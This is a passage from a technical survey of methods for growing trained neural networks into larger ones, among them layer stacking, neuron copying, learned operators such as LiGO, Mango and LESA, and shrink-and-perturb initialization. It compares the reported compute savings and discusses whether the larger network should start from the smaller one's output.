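| Zero | Sets some weights to zero so that the addition has no effect at first | 46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random | Uses random numbers behind a mask that training gradually removes | −25.7% | −13.8% |

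In each case they trained a source model of 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, grew it to 1.1 billion parameters, and trained it on another 97.5 billion tokens. The source had about a quarter of the grown model's non-embedding parameters, so training it took about as much compute as training the grown model on 2.5 billion tokens. Each grown model therefore used about the same total compute as a baseline trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. These speedups include the source model's compute, unlike most of the savings reported for widening.

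Du and colleagues judged stacking the best of the operators they tested. It is the simplest, and it had the lowest training loss and the highest average on standard language tests, 52.8 per cent against 51.5 for the learned map and 50.1 for the baseline. But the three best ways of adding depth differ in speedup by no more than three percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the difference between adding depth and adding width is larger.

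The three successful depth operators all build the new layers from trained ones. Even the zero operator copied trained blocks and set their output matrices to zero. It performed almost as well as stacking, whereas Gong and colleagues' zero version, which had random weights inside the new layers, failed. So the random weights may have done more harm in that earlier test than the zero outputs. The random operator was probably at a disadvantage too, because its designers meant it for growth in many small steps and Du and colleagues used it in a single step.

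We are cautious about concluding that widening doesn't work. HyperCloning's improvements came from widening alone, though its figures exclude the compute used to train the source models, which had seen at least 30 billion tokens. Du and colleagues may also have put widening at a disadvantage by multiplying RMSNorm's gain parameters by √(old width / new width). This correction is right when the added entries are zeros, but it makes the normalized values too small when they are copies. They acknowledge in an appendix that their neuron copying cannot exactly preserve the function of a network that uses RMSNorm.

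### Which layers to copy, and in what order

Du and colleagues offer no theory of why stacking works, but their further experiments rule out some explanations. Stacking an untrained source model did about as well as training from scratch, so repeating the same weights through the network does not help by itself. Stacking a source trained on only 1 billion tokens gave a marked speedup.

The order of the copies also mattered. Du and colleagues grew an 8-layer model to 24 layers by stacking and by interleaving. The two methods did equally well at first, but the interleaved model fell behind as training continued. The researchers attribute this to how many pairs of adjacent layers in the grown model were also adjacent in the source. When a three-layer model is grown to six layers, the result has five adjacent pairs. Stacking gives the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, in which four of the five pairs also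 exist in the source. Interleaving gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, in which only two do. For the 24-layer models, the shares were 91 per cent for stacking and 30 per cent for interleaving.

The share of joins kept cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, they grew a 6-layer model to 24 layers by repeating all or some of its layers. Repeating all six worked best, and repeating only the last three did nearly as well. Repeating only the first three gave a worse result than training from scratch, although it kept 74 per cent of the joins, the same share as repeating the last three. The first few layers are evidently a poor choice to repeat, perhaps because what they do is useful only next to the embedding.

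Growing in several steps did not help either. Du and colleagues stacked a model from 6 layers to 12 and then to 24, training it on 10 billion tokens before each step. Its final average accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than that of a model stacked from 6 layers to 24 at once. This is evidence against Gong and colleagues' repeated doubling, at least on this schedule.

### The 7-billion-parameter result

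For larger models, Du and colleagues trained a source model with a quarter of the final layer count on 10 billion tokens, then stacked four copies of it. Growth factors between 2 and 4 had worked best in their smaller tests.

| Grown model | Training tokens | Speedup over the scratch baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 750 billion | 53.1% at 400 billion tokens, 31.0% at 700 billion |
| 3 billion | 300 billion | 48.6% at 180 billion tokens, 54.5% at 240 billion |
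| 7 billion | 300 billion | 40.8% at 160 billion tokens, 54.6% at 300 billion |

The stacked 7-billion-parameter model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that the baseline reached with 300 billion. The headline speedup of 54.6 per cent comes from this formula:

speedup = (compute from scratch ÷ compute with growth) − 1

With these numbers, the speedup is 300 ÷ 194 − 1 = 0.546, while the share of tokens saved is 1 − 194 ÷ 300, or about 35 per cent. In general, a speedup of s saves a share s ÷ (1 + s) of the compute, so a speedup of 100 per cent would halve the compute. The difference matters when comparing papers, because some report the share saved instead of the speedup. bert2BERT's best figure for its BERT model, for example, is a 45 per cent saving in compute, which is equivalent to a speedup of 82 per cent. Both figures leave out the compute used to train the source model.

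A saving of about a third is substantial, even after counting the compute used to train the source model. The baseline does not seem to have been weak, since after 100 billion tokens the 1.1-billion-parameter baseline scored about the same on language tests as Pythia-1B, a public model of similar size. Stacking also sped up training by about 60 per cent for Samba, a 410-million-parameter model that alternates attention with a different kind of sequence-processing layer, so the gain isn't limited to pure transformers.

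The main weakness is the learning-rate schedule. Du and colleagues set a cosine schedule for a longer run than they could finish, and stopped when other jobs needed the computers. So neither the grown model nor the baseline had completed its decay, the phase in which the loss usually drops quickly. The saving after a full decay could be larger or smaller. A developer who planned to stop at 194 billion tokens would have set the schedule to end there.

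### Stacking as accelerated gradient descent

*Stacking as Accelerated Gradient Descent* (Agarwal, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) explains the benefit of copying layers by comparing it to Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent, a known way to speed up optimization. Nesterov's method first repeats part of the previous step, then computes the gradient at the new point. This reaches the minimum sooner if successive steps tend to point in similar directions.

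Suppose we build a residual network in stages, each time adding one block on top and training it briefly. Let F(t) be the function that the network computes after t stages, and let f(t) be the last block it gained. Agarwal and colleagues treat each stage as a single step of gradient descent that moves the whole function rather than individual weights. The starting point of the next step depends on how the new block begins:

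new block outputs zero: F(t)

new block copies the last one: F(t) + f(t) applied to F(t)

Nesterov's method: F(t) + β × [f(t) applied to F(t − 1)]

Starting the new block at zero gives ordinary gradient descent. Nesterov's method adds the change made by the previous stage, multiplied by a number β below 1. Copying the last block nearly reproduces this. If the copy is scaled by β, the only difference is that it acts on F(t) instead of F(t − 1). F(t) and F(t − 1) are similar if a single stage changes the network only slightly.

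Agarwal and colleagues prove that copying speeds up training for deep linear networks with residual connections. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and a network that starts near the best solution. Let κ be the ratio of the bowl's steepest curvature to its shallowest. After T stages, the excess loss shrinks roughly like exp(−T/√κ) with copying and exp(−T/κ) with zero initialization. If κ is 100, about 10 stages with copying reduce the excess loss as much as 100 with zero initialization, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

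This theory fits Gong and colleagues' finding that zero-output layers learned slowly. It fits Du and colleagues' results less well. Their best method enlarges the network only once and copies all of it, so there is no series of small steps to accelerate. Starting the copied blocks with zero outputs should also have removed the momentum, yet it gave nearly the same speedup. For now, acceleration seems a plausible explanation for adding a few layers at a time at the top, but a weaker one for stacking a whole model at once.

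### Does stacking favour reasoning?

Saunshi, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, claim that growing a model in stages affects what it learns as well as how fast it learns. Their method, MIDAS, repeatedly copies a block of layers from the middle of the network and inserts the copy there. They found that the grown models did better than ordinary ones on tasks that require reasoning or the use of context. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), this held even when the grown and ordinary models had the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

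Saunshi and colleagues suspect that this happens because a stacked model resembles a looped one, which passes its input through the same layers several times. Many reasoning problems require repeating a similar operation, so a network that starts with repeated layers might learn to solve them more easily. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* found a very similar advantage in looped models, which supports the connection. The finding doesn't explain why repeating layers would help with reasoning in either case.

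Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, tested the claim on models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 200 and 400 billion tokens. They added four layers at a time and copied the optimizer state along with the weights. They also tried LIDAS, a variant of MIDAS that centres the copied block on the middle layer. With eight layers in blocks of four, MIDAS copies layers 1 to 4 and LIDAS copies layers 3 to 6. Growth made training 1.29 times as fast.

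| Model | Training | Loss | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | From scratch | 2.18 | 3.7 | 30.1 |
| 360 million | MIDAS | 2.18 | 4.4 | 28.2 |
| 360 million | LIDAS | 2.16 | 4.4 | 31.2 |
| 1.7 billion | From scratch | 1.96 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| 1.7 billion | MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
| 1.7 billion | LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

The last two columns are percentages of correct answers, and the primitives are small artificial tasks such as tracking the values of variables. At 1.7 billion parameters, the grown models clearly did better than the baseline, even though their loss was almost the same. They showed no comparable advantage in recalling facts. At 360 million, the results were mixed, and MIDAS did worse than the baseline on the primitives.

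Kapl and colleagues then trained the models further on mathematical text. At 1.7 billion parameters, MIDAS's lead on word problems shrank to less than one percentage point, but its lead on the primitives grew to almost 13. So the evidence for better reasoning is good on simple artificial tasks but weaker on problems closer to ordinary use.

They also looked for a cause inside the larger models. In ordinary transformers, the later layers often add little to the final answer. On one primitive task, the baseline had nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. Swapping groups of layers also harmed the grown models less than the baseline, as one might expect if neighbouring blocks began as copies.

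However, greater use of the later layers does not fully explain the better scores. Kapl and colleagues also trained a model with LN-Scaling, a change to the normalization meant to make later layers more useful. In their test, the model instead relied on its later layers even less than the baseline did. Yet at 1.7 billion parameters it scored 44.4 per cent on the primitives, above MIDAS, though it scored below the baseline on word problems.

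## Learning the growth operator from data

Layer stacking and neuron copying follow rules that researchers set in advance, whereas a learned operator is fitted to training data. The best-known example is LiGO (linear growth operator), which Wang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*. In LiGO, every weight of the grown model is a weighted sum of the smaller model's weights, and a short training run sets the coefficients.

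### Why the general map is too large

Let vec(Θ) be all the weights of the source model written as one long column of numbers. The most general linear growth operator is then

vec(Θ(new)) = M vec(Θ)

where M is a matrix with one row for each new weight and one column for each old one. Each entry gives the share of one old weight that goes into one new weight. The aim is to find the M that gives the grown model the lowest loss on the training data.

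Take a simplified network with a single square weight matrix per layer, and grow it from 6 layers of width 512 to 12 layers of width 768:

old weights: 6 × 512² ≈ 1.6 million

new weights: 12 × 768² ≈ 7.1 million

entries in M: about 1.1 × 10¹³

Storing M at four bytes per entry would take about 45 terabytes. It would also make no sense to learn 11 trillion numbers just to initialize 7 million parameters that could be trained directly.

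### Splitting the map into width and depth

LiGO first splits M into two parts:

M = L(depth) × R(width)

R widens each source layer separately, and L then mixes the widened layers to make the new ones. This split alone does not make the operator small enough to learn, because an unrestricted linear map from a 512 × 512 matrix to a 768 × 768 matrix has 512² × 768² coefficients, or about 1.5 × 10¹¹. Six layers would need 9.3 × 10¹¹.

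So LiGO also restricts how each matrix can widen. If W is the old matrix, the widened one is

W(wide) = B W Aᵀ

Here A and B are both 768 × 512, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. B makes new rows by combining old rows, which gives the layer more outputs. Aᵀ does the same for columns, which gives it more inputs. For a single entry,

W(wide)[i, j] = sum over k and m of B[i, k] × A[j, m] × W[k, m]

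The coefficient that links old weight (k, m) to new weight (i, j) is now the product B[i, k] × A[j, m], whereas the unrestricted map had a separate number for each pair of old and new weights. A matrix made of these products is called a Kronecker product. Together, A and B have 2 × 768 × 512 = 786,432 entries for each source layer.

The depth part is simpler still. Each new layer is a weighted sum of the widened old layers:

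new layer i = w[i, 1] × wide layer 1 + … + w[i, 6] × wide layer 6

Every weight in a layer shares the same coefficient, so w has only 12 × 6 = 72 entries.

| Form of the map | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Width and depth separated | 9.3 × 10¹¹ |
| B W Aᵀ for width, one coefficient per pair of layers for depth | 4.7 million |

A transformer block has several weight matrices, and LiGO shares some of the growth operator's coefficients among them. It uses the same matrix to widen the embedding and every weight-matrix dimension connected to the residual stream, which keeps the stream consistent. Sharing also leaves fewer coefficients to learn, which Wang and colleagues say helps the operator to be learned quickly from little data.

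### Copying rules as special cases

Net2Net's neuron copying corresponds to particular values of A and B. In the earlier widening example, two hidden units had incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, −1) and outgoing weights 4 and 2. A matrix B with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) copies the first unit, giving incoming weights (1, 2), (3, −1) and (1, 2). In the next layer, a matrix A with rows (½, 0), (0, 1) and (½, 0) splits the first unit's outgoing weight equally between the two copies. The outgoing weights become 2, 2 and 2, and the output is unchanged.

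LiGO can also learn values between these. If the third row of B were (0.5, 0.5), the new unit would have incoming weights of (2, 0.5), halfway between those of the two old units.

Stacking and interleaving correspond to particular values of w. With three source layers, stacking uses the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), then repeats them in the same order. Interleaving uses each row twice before moving to the next. A learned row might be (0.8, 0.2, 0), which would make a new layer mostly from layer 1 with some of layer 2.

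Since the general form of LiGO includes all these rules, its best map must give the larger network a starting loss at least as low as theirs. But a short training run may not find that map, and the network with the lowest starting loss may not train fastest afterwards.

### Training the operator

The source weights stay fixed while the operator learns. At each step, the computer builds the grown model's weights from A, B and w, computes the model's usual loss on a batch of data, and uses the gradients to adjust only A, B and w. After 100 steps, it builds the grown model's weights one last time, discards the operator, and trains all of the grown model's weights in the ordinary way.

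For BERT-Base, these 100 steps took 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, less than 0.1 per cent of the compute for training from scratch. Training the operator for longer barely helped. The grown model still needed about 215,000 ordinary steps to match the baseline after 1,000 operator steps, and 214,000 after 10,000. The extra operator training reduced the overall saving from 44.7 to 38.9 per cent.

The starting values of A and B can matter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Map*, use the same kind of map in reverse, to shrink a model that matches images with text. They found the map hard to train from ordinary random values. Each coefficient is a product of two entries, so its variance is the product of their variances. If the entries of A and B have variance 0.01, the coefficients have variance of only 0.0001, and the new weights come out at the wrong scale. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by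 starting with diagonal matrices, which at first copy some of the old weights.

### What LiGO saved

Wang and colleagues tested LiGO on language models and image transformers. The savings below are relative to training from scratch. Like most of the savings given for widening, they exclude the compute used to train the source model.

| Source model | Grown model | FLOP saved |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Small (6 layers, width 512) | BERT-Base (12 layers, width 768) | 44.7% |
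| BERT-Small | BERT-Large | 30.3% |
| BERT-Base | BERT-Large | 45.2% |
| RoBERTa-Small (6 layers, width 512) | RoBERTa-Base (12 layers, width 768) | 47.2% |
| GPT2-Base (12 layers, width 768) | GPT2-Medium (24 layers, width 1,024) | 22.5% |
| DeiT-S (12 layers, width 384) | DeiT-B (12 layers, width 768) | 55.4% |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT with a different training recipe, and DeiT is an image transformer. Running time fell by 40.7 per cent for BERT-Base and 52 per cent for DeiT-B, slightly less than the saving in FLOP.

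A larger or better-trained source model helped more. BERT-Large gained one and a half times as much from BERT-Base as from BERT-Small. When BERT-Small had trained for only 50,000 steps instead of 220,000, BERT-Base still kept most of its saving, which fell from 44.7 to 35.2 per cent.

The operator alone produced a usable model. DeiT-B classified 72 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly right after the 100 steps. It finished training at 81.7 per cent, compared with 81.1 for the baseline. BERT-Base, fine-tuned on the GLUE language tests straight after growing, averaged 81.0, compared with 80.4 for its source model. With the full training it reached 82.6, compared with 82.3 for the baseline.

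### Why GPT-2 gained less

LiGO saved only half as much on GPT2-Medium as on BERT-Base, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. The relative size of the source model doesn't seem to be the reason. Excluding embeddings, GPT2-Medium has about 3.6 times as many parameters as its source, GPT2-Base, whereas BERT-Base has 4.5 times as many as its source, BERT-Small. Even BERT-Large, with 16 times as many parameters as BERT-Small, gained more from starting with BERT-Small than GPT2-Medium did from starting with GPT2-Base.

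Predicting the next word, as GPT models do, does not seem to be the obstacle either. In a preliminary run, Wang and colleagues grew GPT2-Medium into a 1.5-billion-parameter model and saved about 39 per cent. *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that LiGO saved 38 per cent on a smaller GPT model with different data.

The difference may be partly due to when the saving was measured. The 1.5-billion-parameter run lasted only 15,000 steps and stopped at a loss of 3.3. A head start worth a fixed number of steps is a larger share of a short run than of a long one, so the 39 per cent saving could well have shrunk with more training. The experiments also differed in their data and in the quality of the source model, and none of them isolates the cause.

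### Mango: letting every weight influence every other

LiGO builds new query matrices only from old query matrices, new key matrices only from old key matrices, and so on. Pan and colleagues noticed that attention patterns were similar across layers and heads, and even between a small BERT model and a larger one. They concluded that each new weight should be able to draw on every old weight, and called their operator Mango.

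Mango treats a transformer block as 12 square matrices, four from attention and eight from the feed-forward part. An old weight then has four coordinates: its matrix, row, column and layer. A full map would again need a separate coefficient for every pair of old and new weights. Mango replaces each coefficient with a product of four numbers:

coefficient = (matrix factor) × (row factor) × (column factor) × (layer factor)

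This is the simplest version, with rank 1. Higher-rank versions add several such products together, so they can represent more complicated relationships. To double the width of a 12-layer model from 384 to 768, the rank-1 version has to learn roughly 590,000 numbers. LiGO would need about 7 million, by Pan and colleagues' formulas. So Mango has less freedom than LiGO in how it connects the weights, although it connects more of them.

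As with LiGO, the operator trains for about 100 steps. Pan and colleagues tried ranks of 1, 4, 7 and 10 on small image transformers. Higher ranks tended to make the grown model more accurate right after growth, by 1.19 percentage points in one case, but did not speed up its later training. Together with LiGO's results for longer operator training, this suggests that lowering the starting loss further does little to help later training. Both methods train the operator to minimize that loss, which may be the wrong objective.

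### Other ways to choose the new weights

LeTs, a 2024 method, extends LiGO to many target sizes at once. Zhang and colleagues describe it as learning a compact module and a set of transformations. Choosing the transformation for a given size produces starting weights for a model of that size, so a developer could prepare a family of models from one module.

Evci and colleagues proposed GradMax in 2022. It chooses the weights of new neurons to make the gradient as large as possible, so that the neurons start learning quickly. In the earlier zero-padding example, the new unit had incoming weights (−1, 2), which gave its outgoing weight a gradient of −4 at x = (1, 1). Incoming weights of about (1.58, 1.58) have the same overall length but give the unit a value of about 3.16 and a gradient of about −12.6. The network's output is the same in both cases, but the second unit's outgoing weight will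 change faster under plain gradient descent. Wang and colleagues group GradMax with methods that are hard to apply to large transformers because they add one neuron at a time or require a search that takes a lot of computation.

*LESA* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate small network to predict a missing layer. Llama 3 8B, Meta's public 8-billion-parameter model, has 32 layers and therefore 30 sets of three consecutive layers. For each set, the predictor receives the outer two layers and learns to reproduce the middle one. After training, it receives two neighbouring layers and predicts a new layer to insert between them. The predictor works on a compressed description of each matrix, which lists how much the matrix contains of each pattern in a shared set. Training the predictor takes less than five minutes.

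At first, the predicted weights were typically about a seventh of the proper size. Yang and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the loss that rewards predictions of the right overall size. But a predictor that minimizes squared error will also shrink its guesses when its inputs contain little information about the answer, so this predictor may have learned less about the missing layers than Yang and colleagues suggest. They report equally low errors on layers held out from training, but those layers came from Llama 3 8B and fine-tuned versions of it, so they are probably very similar to the training examples. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data raised the grown model's starting perplexity from 6.35 to more than 39,000.

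In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues added 16 layers to Llama 3 8B, which brought it to 11.5 billion parameters, and trained it further on recent Wikipedia text. They compared the result with two copying methods. LLaMA Pro copies a few selected layers, and SOLAR stacks the source model's last 24 layers on top of its first 24.

| Method | Perplexity after training | Average benchmark score |
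|---|---|---|
| LESA | 5.13 | 64.3 |
| LLaMA Pro | 5.44 | 62.7 |
| SOLAR | 8.09 | 47.9 |

Part of LESA's lead over SOLAR probably comes from the training method. Yang and colleagues trained only the new layers for LESA and LLaMA Pro, but all layers for SOLAR. When they trained all layers of a LESA model, its loss also fell more slowly and fluctuated. The source model had a perplexity of 5.20 on what appears to be the same text, so adding and training 3.5 billion parameters improved it little.

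Of the learned operators described here, only LESA has been tested above 1.5 billion parameters. That test did not compare LESA with training from scratch, so it does not show whether LESA saves compute. Yang and colleagues also enlarged models with 24, 32 and 70 billion parameters, but measured only their perplexity before further training. LESA's perplexity was lower than SOLAR's on all three, at 2.62 against 4.21 for the largest. On a small mixture-of-experts model, LESA failed badly, with a perplexity of 1,923 compared with 76.5 for SOLAR and 7.7 for the source model.

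### Do learned operators beat simple rules?

The published comparisons conflict, and each research team found that its own method worked best. The table shows the share of FLOP saved by two learned operators and by bert2BERT, which uses a fixed copying rule.

| Grown model | Tested by | bert2BERT | LiGO | Mango |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Wang and colleagues | 29.0% | 44.7% | – |
| BERT-Base | Pan and colleagues | 35.6% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
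| DeiT-B | Wang and colleagues | 40.8% | 55.4% | – |
| DeiT-B | Pan and colleagues | 64.4% | 55.7% | 76.4% |
| GPT-Base | Pan and colleagues | 43.2% | 38.1% | 59.9% |

LiGO beat bert2BERT in both of Wang and colleagues' tests and lost to it in all three of Pan and colleagues'. The two BERT experiments used source models of different shapes, but both DeiT experiments grew the same source to the same size. LiGO's saving was almost identical in the two DeiT experiments, while bert2BERT's was 41 per cent in Wang and colleagues' and 64 per cent in Pan and colleagues'. Results for the same rule evidently depend heavily on who implements it and how, so a lead of a few percentage points in any one paper is weak evidence that one rule is better.

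Comparisons with progressive stacking are probably also skewed in favour of the learned operator. On BERT-Base, Wang and colleagues report a saving of 34.1 per cent for progressive stacking and 44.7 per cent for LiGO. Progressive stacking trains its own small model as part of the run, so its figure probably includes that compute, while LiGO's leaves out the training of BERT-Small. Including BERT-Small's 220,000 steps would take about 12 points off LiGO's saving, enough to cancel its lead. Pan and colleagues' comparison of Mango with progressive stacking has the same problem.

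In the fairest comparison, from *Stacking Your Transformers*, the learned map only matched stacking at adding depth and did worse than neuron copying at adding width. Du and colleagues wrote their own version of LiGO, which might not have performed as well as the original. Still, a developer who only wants more layers has little reason to learn a map when stacking works as well and doesn't require training one. The case for learned operators is stronger when a model must grow in both width and depth, since stacking cannot widen it. However, the largest such test against a model trained from scratch is LiGO's short run at 1.5 billion parameters.

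## Whether the larger network should start with the smaller one's output

Net2Net, LEMON and HyperCloning all try to make the larger network start with the same output as the smaller one, and LiGO and Mango train their operators to minimize the larger network's starting loss. Stacking does neither, yet it works at least as well for adding depth. So it is unclear whether preserving the smaller network's output is worth the effort.

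### What preserving the output protects

The basic argument for preserving the smaller network's output is that if the loss jumps after growth, the larger network must use compute just to recover the smaller one's performance. Chen and colleagues designed Net2Net to avoid this period of poor performance.

Preserving the smaller network's output can also make it easier to choose the learning rate and other training settings. Mallik and colleagues found the best settings for a simple network 48 units wide and used the same settings on wider ones. As the growth factor rose, these settings worked worse for training from scratch and for an operator that changes the output. They worked better for Net2Net, which preserves the output.

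Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *μpscaling Small Models* that a widened network can match its source from the start through every later training step, if the learning rates change along with the weights. The small network from the earlier widening example, with outgoing weights of 4 and 2, can be widened by replacing each hidden unit with two copies. At x = (1, 1), the gradient for the first unit's incoming weights is −4 × 4 × (1, 1) = (−16, −16) in the source. Each copy has an outgoing weight of 2, so its gradient is (−8, −8), and its incoming weights need twice the learning rate to change by the same amount. The gradient for the outgoing weight is −12 in both networks, but each copy has half the original outgoing weight, so that weight needs half the rate. If the source's rate is 0.01, the incoming weights then move from (1, 2) to (1.16, 2.16) in both networks, and the copies' outgoing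 weights add up to 4.12, as in the source.

If a layer's outputs multiply by k(out) and its inputs by k(in), plain gradient descent needs

new rate = old rate × k(out) ÷ k(in)

Adam's updates depend little on the scale of the gradients, so its new learning rate is the old one divided by k(in). Ma and colleagues also copy and rescale the optimizer state. Their rules agree with μP (maximal update parametrization), an existing set of rules for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates with width so that settings tuned on a narrow network also suit a wide one.

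But a larger network that matches its source at every training step can never do better than it. Ma and colleagues therefore add noise to the copied weights. They tune the amount of noise and allow zero, which would amount to training the small network for longer. In all their experiments, the tuned amount was above zero, even though the noise raised the starting loss above the source's final loss. The loss then fell sharply within a few steps.

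### How well the starting loss predicts the final loss

*Landscape-Aware Growing* describes a direct test for added depth. The researchers trained a 12-layer BERT model for 500,000 steps and grew it to 16 layers with 30 operators. The operators differed in where they put the new layers, how they grouped them, and whether the new layers were copies of existing ones or randomly initialized. Each grown model then trained for another 100,000 steps on the same data in the same order.

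The starting loss was a poor guide to the final loss. Operators that started with a higher loss tended to finish with a lower one, with a correlation of −0.51 between the two. The loss after 5,000 steps of training had a correlation of 0.98 with the final loss, and a useful ranking of the operators appeared within the first 200 steps.

The researchers therefore choose the operator with the lowest loss after a short trial, as in the stacking run described earlier. They also tested this on a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, using trials of 2,000 steps instead of 200.

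| How to choose the operator | Final loss, BERT | Final loss, 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 30 in hindsight | 1.746 | 2.125 |
| Lowest loss after a short trial | 1.746 | 2.127 |
| Always stack the last block on top | 1.775 | 2.136 |
| Lowest loss at the start | 1.788 | 2.140 |

The trials take little compute for BERT, at 6,000 steps in total. For the larger model, 30 trials of 2,000 steps add up to 60,000, more than half the length of the run they are meant to improve. A developer would need to test fewer operators or use shorter trials.

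In both experiments, the operator with the lowest starting loss put random layers on top, where they barely affected the output but contained nothing the source had learned. Copied layers can disturb the output more and still be more useful, so the negative correlation does not mean that disrupting a network helps it. The pool also contained no exactly function-preserving operator, though some came close, with a starting loss of about 1.825 against the source's 1.823. Each operator had only one trial, so small differences between them could be chance.

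*Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) reports more mixed results for added width. Copying units exactly was the best default for short runs and for training that involves randomness. In longer runs without randomness, a method that does not clone units could do better. This fits the problem of identical copies, since random effects such as dropout can make them different.

### Copied, random and zero layers

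Bu compared starting values for new layers in a more extreme case, training language models with one transformer block or none and then expanding them to many blocks. Random layers and copied layers worked best, though copying is only possible when the smaller model has a block. Setting all the new weights to zero kept the output unchanged, but it also blocked the gradients, so the new layers could not learn.

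Bu concludes that function preservation conflicts with feature learning, in which every layer's values keep a steady typical size and change substantially during training. This is true of layers made entirely of zeros. Bu also applies the conclusion to copied layers with only some matrices set to zero, but the evidence for that is weaker. A block whose output matrices are zero starts learning on the first step, and in Du and colleagues' tests such blocks gave nearly the same speedup as stacking.

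Bu found that when the smaller network has several layers, copying all of them works better than repeating only the last. Stacking and interleaving did about equally well, whereas Du and colleagues had found that interleaving did worse than stacking.

His convergence analysis suggests why the starting loss may matter so little. It estimates how much higher the final loss will be after progressive training than after training at full size throughout:

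gap ≈ s × (L(small) − L(large)) + (d² − d₀²) ÷ 2S

Here L(small) and L(large) are the lowest losses the two networks can reach. S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and s is the share of that sum that falls before growth. The new layers' weights are a distance d from their best values at the moment of growth, and d₀ is that distance for random weights at the start of a full-size run. Random new layers make the second term zero. Copied layers make it negative, and so reduce the gap, if they are closer to the best values than random layers are. The loss just after growth does not appear in the formula. But the analysis assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that the best large network contains the best small one unchanged.

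Bu also tested whether a jump in the loss means that the earlier training was wasted. In one run, he expanded the network after 80 per cent of the steps, and the loss jumped. He then trained a full-size network from random weights for the same 120,000 steps that the grown network had after expansion, with the same learning-rate schedule. The grown network finished with a much lower loss, so it had kept much of the small network's progress despite the jump.

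### Shrinking the inherited weights

A trained network can become worse at learning new things. Researchers call this loss of plasticity and have studied it mainly in continual learning, where a network keeps training on new data. According to Mallik and colleagues, it tends to occur alongside inactive units, growing weights, and internal values that vary in only a few independent directions. Something similar could hold back a grown network if large inherited weights dominate the signal and leave the new units with little influence.

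In 2020, Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink-and-perturb, which multiplies the trained weights by a number below 1 and adds random noise before training continues. Mallik and colleagues adapted it to growth:

new weights = λ × G(old weights) + noise

G enlarges each weight matrix, and λ is the shrink factor. In their preferred version, shrink-zero-perturb, G fills the added places with zeros, so the new weights consist only of noise. They set λ to 0.4, as Ash and Adams had, and draw the noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√width. At a width of 1,024, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so an inherited weight of 0.1 becomes 0.04 plus or minus roughly 0.03. The same rule applies to every weight, so the operator doesn't require the special corrections that function-preserving methods make for normalization and attention.

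G needs added noise because it gives each new unit zero incoming and zero outgoing weights, which would otherwise leave the unit with no gradient. When Mallik and colleagues grew a model from 32 million to 286 million parameters, the final loss was 2.76 without noise, 2.50 with noise that had a standard deviation of only 0.0001, and 2.46 with the standard amount.

Shrinking then gives the new units more influence. If an old unit receives a signal Wh and a new one receives only noise weights E times the same input h, their relative strength is roughly

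new ÷ old ≈ size of Eh ÷ (λ × size of Wh)

Reducing λ from 1 to 0.4 makes the signal from the new units 2.5 times as strong relative to that of the old units. Values of λ between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best across several model sizes and training lengths. Much higher values left the inherited weights dominant, and much lower ones erased too much of what the source had learned.

Mallik and colleagues also tried simpler versions, which copied the weights or padded them with zeros. Adding noise improved both, and shrinking the weights improved them further. Every version got back to the source network's loss within a few steps, which weakens the argument about wasted work. But only shrink-zero-perturb learned at least as fast as the baseline trained from scratch at every width tested.

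### Comparisons with Net2Net and HyperCloning

Mallik and colleagues then widened GPT-2-style language models, keeping the depth at 8 layers. Models grown with shrink-zero-perturb learned faster than models trained from scratch, at sizes of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and reached a lower final loss at 20 tokens per parameter. The method also beat Net2Net in models of up to 610 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the grown model scored higher than the scratch baseline on all six benchmarks, including 64.6 against 60.2 per cent on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The benchmark comparison used only one model of each kind, and some of the other scores were close to guessing.

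The comparison with HyperCloning is more recent and more revealing. These are the validation losses as the grown model trained, after widening from 77 million to 287 million parameters:

| Training compute (FLOP) | HyperCloning | Shrink-zero-perturb |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.18 | 3.14 |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.81 | 2.02 |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| 9.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.69 | 1.67 |

The large early lead had almost disappeared by the end. HyperCloning's initial loss was also oddly high. Another 77-million-parameter model in the same tests finished with a loss of 1.98, so the source's loss was probably around 2, and a network that preserved its output should have started there. The width grew by a factor of 2.5, which makes HyperCloning inexact, and training at a high learning rate may have undone much of what it did preserve. The test therefore partly measures whether a preserved output survives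 the first training steps, and HyperCloning's early losses are weak evidence of how well it would do with a gentler restart.

### Effective rank

Mallik and colleagues looked inside the grown networks for an explanation. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Effective rank measures how many directions matter. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, compute it by dividing each singular value by their sum, to get shares p, and then taking

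effective rank = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. Values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75, and values of 1 and 0 give 1.

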